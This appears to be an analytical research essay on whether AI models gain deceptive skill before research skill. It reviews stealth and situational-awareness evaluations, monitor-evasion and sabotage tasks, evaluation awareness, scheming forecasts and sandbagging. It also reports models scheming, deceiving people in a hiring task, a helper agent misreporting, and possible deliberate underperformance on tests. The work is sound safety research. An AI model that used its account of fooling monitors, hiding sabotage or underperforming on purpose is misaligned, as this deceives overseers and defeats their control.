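Of the two Claude models in the table, Opus 5 is the more capable, but it deceived less than Haiku 4.5 in tool use and more in coding. Estimating difficulty by fitting a curve to these rates against capability would give a negative slope for tool use and a positive one for coding. Neither slope would measure how hard it is to deceive, because *DecepEval* counts misrepresentations without testing whether anybody believed them.

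Inability can also raise a deception score. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances. They gave the models no instruction or incentive to lie. They looked for cases where a model got a question about a long chain wrong but a simpler question about the same chain right. They treat this as a possible sign that the model knew the correct answer to the long question, but accept that the question could have been too hard.

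To separate ability from willingness, Wu and colleagues added a measure of whether a model's errors consistently favour one conclusion. Both measures rose with difficulty for most models, which they interpret as evidence of deception. But a model that can't follow long chains and assumes by default that a connection exists would score high on both. If such errors count as deception, a model can appear to become more honest just by getting better at logic.

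### Measuring propensity separately

Most tests of ability assume that having more of it always helps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues that this is wrong for propensities, because too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. It replaces the usual rising curve with the product of two logistic curves:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the model succeeds, a is the slope, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money, and there is $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one. Even a slight preference for red can lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200, the range is wider, and only a strong preference for red will lead to the wrong choice. When too much of the tendency can never make the model fail, u is infinite and the formula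 becomes the ordinary item response model.

Deception may well work best within a middle range of willingness. A model that is too reluctant never tries to deceive, while one that lies at every opportunity will be caught. A model's success would then depend on its skill and on how well its willingness suits the situation, so a tester would need to estimate both.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* measured colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge, but did not test deception. Twelve models received prompts pushing them in either direction at seven graded strengths. The measured tendency usually followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, though for one model's introversion it was only 0.12. Adding propensity ratings to capability ratings improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks for ten of the twelve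 models, but the average gain was only 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

The same graded prompts could help test deception. If success rises as the instruction gets stronger and then levels off, willingness is probably no longer the limit. Pressure can also provoke refusals, so the tester should look for the highest score at any strength instead of assuming that the strongest prompt is best. However, one model stayed cautious about questions beyond its knowledge even when told to answer boldly, and the researchers could not tell whether it was unable to follow the instruction or was resisting it. A model that failed to deceive on request would raise the same doubt.

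### When a model suspects a test

Google DeepMind found that whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test depends on what kind of test it thinks it is, although people usually expect an improvement. The company's interpretability team studied Gemini in three sets of scenarios. In one, an AI administrator has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit and discovers that some data are missing. In another, the model can look up a secret number that it is supposed to guess.

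Gemini acted less unethically than usual when it reasoned that it was in a safety test or a trap, and more unethically when it reasoned that it was solving a puzzle or playing a role in a simulation. The team doesn't claim that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Even so, the deception rate in an artificial scenario could be higher or lower than in real use.

Experiments show that telling a model whether it is being tested can change its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a marker behaviour linked to evaluation. Adding a note that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, while a note that it was not an evaluation almost eliminated it. A note that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate models in deployment.

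*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models may also misbehave in tests to please the researchers. In a small OpenAI model, strengthening internal features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did. A high scheming rate could therefore partly reflect models giving researchers the result they seem to want.

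Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test. Apollo Research found that models explicitly recognised a test and took it into account in less than 1% of cases, and Ruan and colleagues saw no sign of such recognition in their models' reasoning. But in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations using the internal activity of all six models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did show awareness. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

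It is also a problem when a model says too often that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

All this matters less for measuring deceptive skill than for measuring propensity. A test of whether a model would deceive its developers may be unreliable if the model doesn't treat the scenario as real, but a tester measuring skill can openly present the task as a game. Mafia was presented to the models as a game, which gave them a reason to lie well.

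### Dating the skill from caught schemers

Developers' corrections could affect when scheming first appears. The informal forecast *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be* assumes that developers quickly remove any scheming they catch, and infers that scheming would arise without prompting only around the point where models are capable enough to get away with it.

If this is right, the first lasting case of scheming is weak evidence of when models became skilled at deception. On the invented curves, a model needs a capability of 2.13 to deceive successfully half the time and 4.97 to succeed 99% of the time. If correction eliminates scheming in every model below 4.97, and capability grows by 0.55 units a year, lasting scheming would appear about five years after models could deceive successfully half the time. Models reach a 50% success rate at research at 2.49,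 so research would seem to come first even though deception was the easier skill.

Developers might notice even later, because successful scheming is by definition hard to see. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of detection, the first detection takes 100 attempts on average. Many of the cases developers catch will be clumsy ones, so developers who judge by those cases will underestimate the most skilled schemers.

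The test evidence only partly fits the argument. The early Opus 4 schemed in ways that would probably have failed, so models attempt scheming before they can succeed, at least in tests that invite it. Without a nudge, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. If Anthropic's training caused the drop, it reduced scheming without eliminating it.

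Training against scheming could also teach a model to hide it. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about work with OpenAI, describes an attempt to train scheming away using deliberative alignment, OpenAI's best alignment technique at the time. The speaker stresses that this was the easy case, in which the model had not been told to resist the training. Success in that case would not show that the same training works on a capable schemer.

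The forecast's guesses also vary greatly with how careful the developer is. At the level just below a professional researcher, the chance of scheming is put at 2% for the most careful developers and 18% for the least careful. At the professional level, the figures are 10% and 50%. Two equally able models could therefore begin scheming at different times if one developer was more careful than the other.

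### Making the scores comparable

The fairest comparison would use tasks that openly allow deception and give the model a clear reason to deceive well, just as research tasks give it a clear reason to solve the problem. The tester would score whether a fixed opponent ends up believing the falsehood, and would report w and s separately. For both deception and research, the model would get the same tools and number of attempts, equally detailed advice, and the best prompt from an equally thorough search.

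If the model still refused, the tester could fine-tune one copy on easy lies and another, equally long, on easy research problems. A large improvement at hard deception, with little change at hard research, would suggest that the original deception score was low because the model was unwilling to deceive. The tester could then train both skills further until neither improved, as in the controlled comparison of model families described earlier. Some of the later gains would come from learning, so the final scores may exceed what the original model could do.

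Another check would be to describe the same deception task as a game, a safety test and ordinary work. If w changed but s stayed the same, the description would mainly have affected willingness. If s changed too, the model might be choosing when to try or failing on purpose in some versions, so its highest success rate would be only a lower limit on its skill.

Even then, a model could resist the fine-tuning and underperform under every description, although doing so consistently would take considerable skill. Lying in a game with permission may also take less skill than deceiving a real developer, which also requires knowing how the developer monitors the model and when it is safe to act. Testing those skills requires a realistic situation, and the more realistic it is, the harder it is to tell a model that can't deceive from one that has decided not to.

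## What results on the same models show about the order

The most direct way to see whether deception or research is harder for AI models is to test the same model on both. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured each skill separately, but they rarely included the same models, and their tests differ in almost every design choice that can change a ranking.

### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness

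In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues tested seven models from four developers for two abilities they think a successful schemer needs. One is stealth, the ability to pursue a hidden goal without the overseer noticing, while appearing to work on an official task. The other is situational awareness, which Carlsmith also considers necessary for scheming. Every stealth test told the model to pursue the hidden goal, so those results measure ability more than propensity.

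Each of the five stealth tests gives an AI agent an ordinary office job, a secret second goal and an overseer. In one, the agent has to sabotage a user's plans and remove the evidence. In another, it advises a person on a hiring decision and tries to steer them towards the worse candidate. In a third, it tries to profit from breaking rules that somebody checks only now and then. In the last two, it tries to get forbidden information past a monitor, which reads only some messages in one test and reads everything but makes mistakes in the other.

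In each of the eleven awareness tests, the agent works on a computer where something stops it from finishing its task, such as a disabled tool. Nobody explains the obstacle, so the agent has to notice it and find a way around it.

A model passes a stealth test if it does better than the top half of the people who tried it. It passes an awareness test if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts. Phuong and colleagues argue that severe harm from scheming requires both abilities, so they consider a model safe in this respect if it passes fewer than nine of the eleven awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests.

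| Model | Stealth tests passed | Awareness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 4 | 0 of 11 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |

The totals differ because only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro took the hiring test, and o1 refused the cover-up test. No model came near the danger level for either ability. Phuong and colleagues write that the models passed two of the five stealth tests between them, but their detailed results show that Deep Think also passed a third, about breaking rules.

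The models did worst on tasks that people did well on. In the cover-up test, the top human participants averaged 76 points out of 100. Deep Think scored 65, and none of the other models reached 20. Most of them found the information they needed but did not work out how to hide what they had done. Against the monitor that read everything, people succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

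In the hiring test, the models did at least as well as people. Participants with an honest assistant almost always chose the better candidate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro secretly worked against them, 43% chose the worse one and suspected nothing, compared with 32% when a human researcher did the same, though the difference is not statistically significant. Human saboteurs often told outright lies, and about 12% of their attempts failed because the participant caught them. The models mostly slanted the facts instead. They also replied much faster, so people relied on them more. When Phuong and colleagues slowed Gemini's replies, its rate of undetected success fell by 8 percentage points, which accounts for most of its lead.

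### Why these scores do not give a difficulty

Even this one study can't show whether stealth or awareness is harder, because the pass marks differ. In the stealth test where the monitor read only some messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 23% of attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 21%. Both failed because people did better, but both would have passed under the 20% pass mark used in the awareness tests.

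The human pass marks are uncertain because only five people took the cover-up test and only seven took the test with the partial monitor. If one more of those seven had succeeded, the human success rate would have been 14 percentage points higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which only just passed that test, could have failed it.

Better models also did not always score higher. Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends more computing power on reasoning, scored more than three times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the cover-up test. But Deep Think never got past the partial monitor, while Pro did in 35% of attempts. The margin of error on Deep Think's 0% result reaches 28%, about what ten attempts would give, so it may have had fewer than the 50 attempts planned for each model.

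OpenAI's o1 is generally more capable than GPT-4o, but it did worse against both monitors, succeeding 2% of the time against each, compared with 6.5% and 11% for GPT-4o. It refused the cover-up test, so it may have been reluctant in these two tests as well. Or it may have needed different prompts, because Phuong and colleagues searched for the best prompts using only Gemini models and reused them for the others. A curve fitted to the two OpenAI models alone would show stealth success falling as capability rises, so it would give no usable estimate of stealth's difficulty.

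### What the external reviewers dispute

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) assesses this argument by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praise Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but conclude that the evidence only weakly supports the claim that a model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

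Phuong and colleagues reason that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the best people, which they put at the 95th percentile. Barrett and colleagues first question whether severe harm takes that much stealth, since a single bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

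Both examples were accidents, so they show how much ordinary checks can miss, but not how hard it is to get a harmful change past them on purpose. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe economic harm. Their broader point is stronger. An AI system may work faster than people can check it, and its developer may have commercial reasons to check it less, so deceiving people would take less skill.

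The reviewers also reject the premise that a model needs both abilities. The people who deploy a model may tell it what it would otherwise have to discover, or give it access that makes stealth unnecessary. One of Google DeepMind's own results supports this, since agents succeeded far more often on the awareness tests when Phuong and colleagues told them about the settings that mattered.

This disagreement could change whether dangerous deception or useful research comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers on the general capability scale, that basic awareness requires 2.8, useful research requires 3.0, and dangerous stealth requires 3.2. If a schemer needs both awareness and stealth, dangerous deception requires 3.2 and comes after research. If either is enough because the surroundings supply the other, dangerous deception requires only 2.8 and comes before research.

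Barrett and colleagues also find the tests too narrow. By their count, nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the agent notices that it has to change a settings file. They estimate that the suite contains about three different tests. Each test takes place in a single session, so the tests don't measure what a model with a memory could learn about its situation over weeks of work.

The reviewers consider only two of the stealth tests informative: the cover-up test and the one with a monitor that reads everything. A model that is good at concealment could still fail the rule-breaking test because it plans badly. The hiring test measures persuasion and speed as much as stealth. A ranking that uses a total such as "two of five" therefore adds together different skills, and another selection of tests could give quite a different total.

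The reviewers' last objection is that failing a test doesn't prove inability. The model might have underperformed on purpose, or understood its situation without acting on that knowledge. In real use, it might also have tools and memory that the test left out. The reviewers ask how much more likely a failure would be if the skill were missing than if it were present. They give no numbers. As an invented example, suppose a model without the skill fails 95% of the time, and a model with the skill fails 50% of the time for one of these other reasons. If we start with even odds that the skill is missing, a failure raises the probability only to about 66%.

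A model could also fail all of 50 independent attempts by chance and still have a true success rate of up to 5.8%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. That uncertainty hardly matters when the pass mark is 50%, but it matters a great deal if a single success could cause a disaster.

The reviewers invited Google DeepMind to comment on a draft. Phuong and colleagues had already acknowledged several of the problems in their paper, including the small human samples, the somewhat arbitrary pass marks and the lack of any protection against deliberate underperformance. They argue that the tests are easy compared with real scheming, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to be dangerous. This is reasonable for a model that does its best, but it doesn't hold for one that hides its skill. The tests also can't be very easy, since nearly half the people failed against the monitor that read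 everything.

### Research that agents can and cannot do

Google DeepMind's study includes no research test, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for testing research that can't be scored automatically. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

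The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about how the personalities that language models adopt are organised and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table differ from the data a model is used to. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional computing power for experiments, and full access to the web.

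The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own early approaches, but found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing almost impossible to understand. The agents tested promising ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and moved on to less ambitious ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that none could work, which one grader called a "proof by example"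 fallacy.

Two rejections are a small sample. A model that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and one that succeeded 78% of the time would do so 5% of the time. The grades are stronger evidence than the count, because both papers fell well short of acceptance. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the leading researchers in the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and they say this could have influenced their work.

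The result also depends on the scoring rule. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers unread because they exceeded its page limit, which an assistant could have fixed in an afternoon. The poor choice of experiments was the real failure of research skill, and a fair comparison with deception would have to score the two kinds of mistake separately.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. It found a more realistic dataset than Claude had, but it ran experiments too small to settle the question, contributed nothing new, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

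Kirgis and colleagues put far more work into elicitation than Google DeepMind did in its stealth tests. They ran trials, studied the records and revised the instructions several times before the main experiment. In the early trials, Claude worked without extended reasoning, and its papers were too poor to send to the original authors. A tester who compared those papers with the results of carefully prompted deception would have overestimated how hard research is.

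Refusals are a problem for research tests too. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If developers set such limits, a low research score may reflect what the developer allows rather than what the model could do.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Developers report much more progress, but mostly on a different kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can complete clearly specified assignments under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI made these measurements itself.

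OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Counting successes that needed human help can make research look much easier than it is for the model alone, and this can change a ranking considerably. In the invented example used throughout, GPT-4 solves 10% of the research problems and GPT-5 solves 60%, which puts the difficulty of research at 2.49. If half of each model's successes had required a person to step in, the unaided scores would be 5% and 30%, and the difficulty would rise to 3.07. Research would then be 0.94 units harder than deception instead of 0.36.

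Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a real research task, but the model has the question, the method and the answer to aim for. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic also points to Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions. Anthropic reports that figure itself, and a language model judges which sessions succeed.

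None of this contradicts the two rejected papers. Agents can do many well-defined parts of research but still do badly when they have to decide what would count as an answer. How research ranks against deception therefore depends heavily on which kind of work a tester chooses.

### Models with a result for each skill

Three models have results relevant to both deception and research. The stealth results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Phuong and colleagues, and the deception rates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *DecepEval*.

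| Model | Test dates | Deception result | Research result | Pass marks (deception; research) | Elicitation (deception; research) | Order supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025; 2026 | Passed 1 of 4 stealth tests | 50% time horizon of one hour on METR's mostly software tasks | Better than the top half of people; 50% success | Prompts developed for Gemini; tools and agent software | None |
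| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | No deceptive results found in its two research papers | Original authors rejected both papers | None; conference acceptance | No instruction to deceive; six days and repeated preparation | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Misrepresented facts in 32% to 48% of runs with an inducement | No new contribution on one open question | None; conference standard | Pressure and incentives; OpenAI's agent software and less preparation | None |

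None of these studies set out to compare deception with research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has pass rates for both skills, but they are hard to compare because only the research tasks have a length in human working time. Passing one stealth test in four could mean that deception is harder than an hour of programming, or only that those particular tests would take a person much longer than an hour.

For Claude Opus 4.8, both results come from the same six-day runs, so at least the tools and time were the same. The model also had a reason to deceive. It was told to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, but its reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never accepted the work in many rounds of review. Inventing better results might have persuaded the reviewer to accept it.

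Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and code and found no sign of this. The agents started with more attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. In five cases, a helper agent reported something false, whether by mistake or on purpose, and the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught the error. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' propensity to deceive, but it is almost no evidence of how skilled they are at it, because a success rate can't be calculated without any attempts.

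GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to suggesting an order, because it often misrepresented facts but failed at open-ended research. This doesn't show that it learned to deceive first, because deception was held to a lower standard. *DecepEval* did not require anyone to believe the false statement, and making a false statement takes very little skill. If research were judged the same way, every paper the model submitted would count regardless of quality, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be considered able to do research too.

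In January 2026, METR found that, across many models, those with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring other models and at completing hidden side tasks. This suggests that deceptive skill rises with general capability, as it did in Mafia. But it doesn't show whether deception or research needs more ability, because both improve together.

Results from different models can't reliably fill the gaps, because the pass marks for deception and research differ enormously. Gemini 2.5 Pro could mislead people about a hiring decision in 2025, while Claude Opus 4.8 could not write an acceptable paper in 2026, so deception seems to have come first by at least a year. But the standard for deception was the performance of a few dozen researchers who had probably never practised sabotaging a hiring decision, and the standard for research was a conference where experts compete with work that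 took them months.

One could just as easily choose the opposite pair of results. Agents in 2026 did all the engineering for a research project, while no model in 2025 could cover up its sabotage as well as the best of five people. Models would then seem further ahead in research than in deception, although the later models might well be better at the cover-up too. The order depends on which pair is chosen, so this evidence doesn't establish a robust one.

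### The same weakness in both skills

We may learn more from why the models failed than from their scores. Google DeepMind's researchers saw models keep trying the same failed approach against the monitor that read everything. In the longest stealth test, which took about 100 steps, no model found a coherent strategy by exploring and learning as it went. The research agents of 2026 had a similar problem. They corrected small mistakes and reran experiments, but when an approach failed, neither of the Claude agents started over, even with most of its time and money left.

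In the exceptional cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro got past the partial monitor, it had usually questioned its first approach and begun to run systematic experiments on how the monitor worked, as a scientist would. If models struggle with long deceptions and open-ended research for the same reason, training that fixes the problem in one would probably improve the other. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point that stealth requires creativity, planning and an understanding of other people. Developers will keep improving these abilities because they also make products more useful.

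This is still a conjecture. The two groups of tests used different models, more than a year apart, and similar behaviour can have different causes. The research agents may have stopped too early because they had a poor sense of time, which would hardly matter in a short deception. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline.

Learning to start over would probably also help models more with research than with deception, since a failed deception may already have alerted the overseer. Google DeepMind's tests were unusually lenient in this respect, because the agent could keep trying against some of the monitors after failing.
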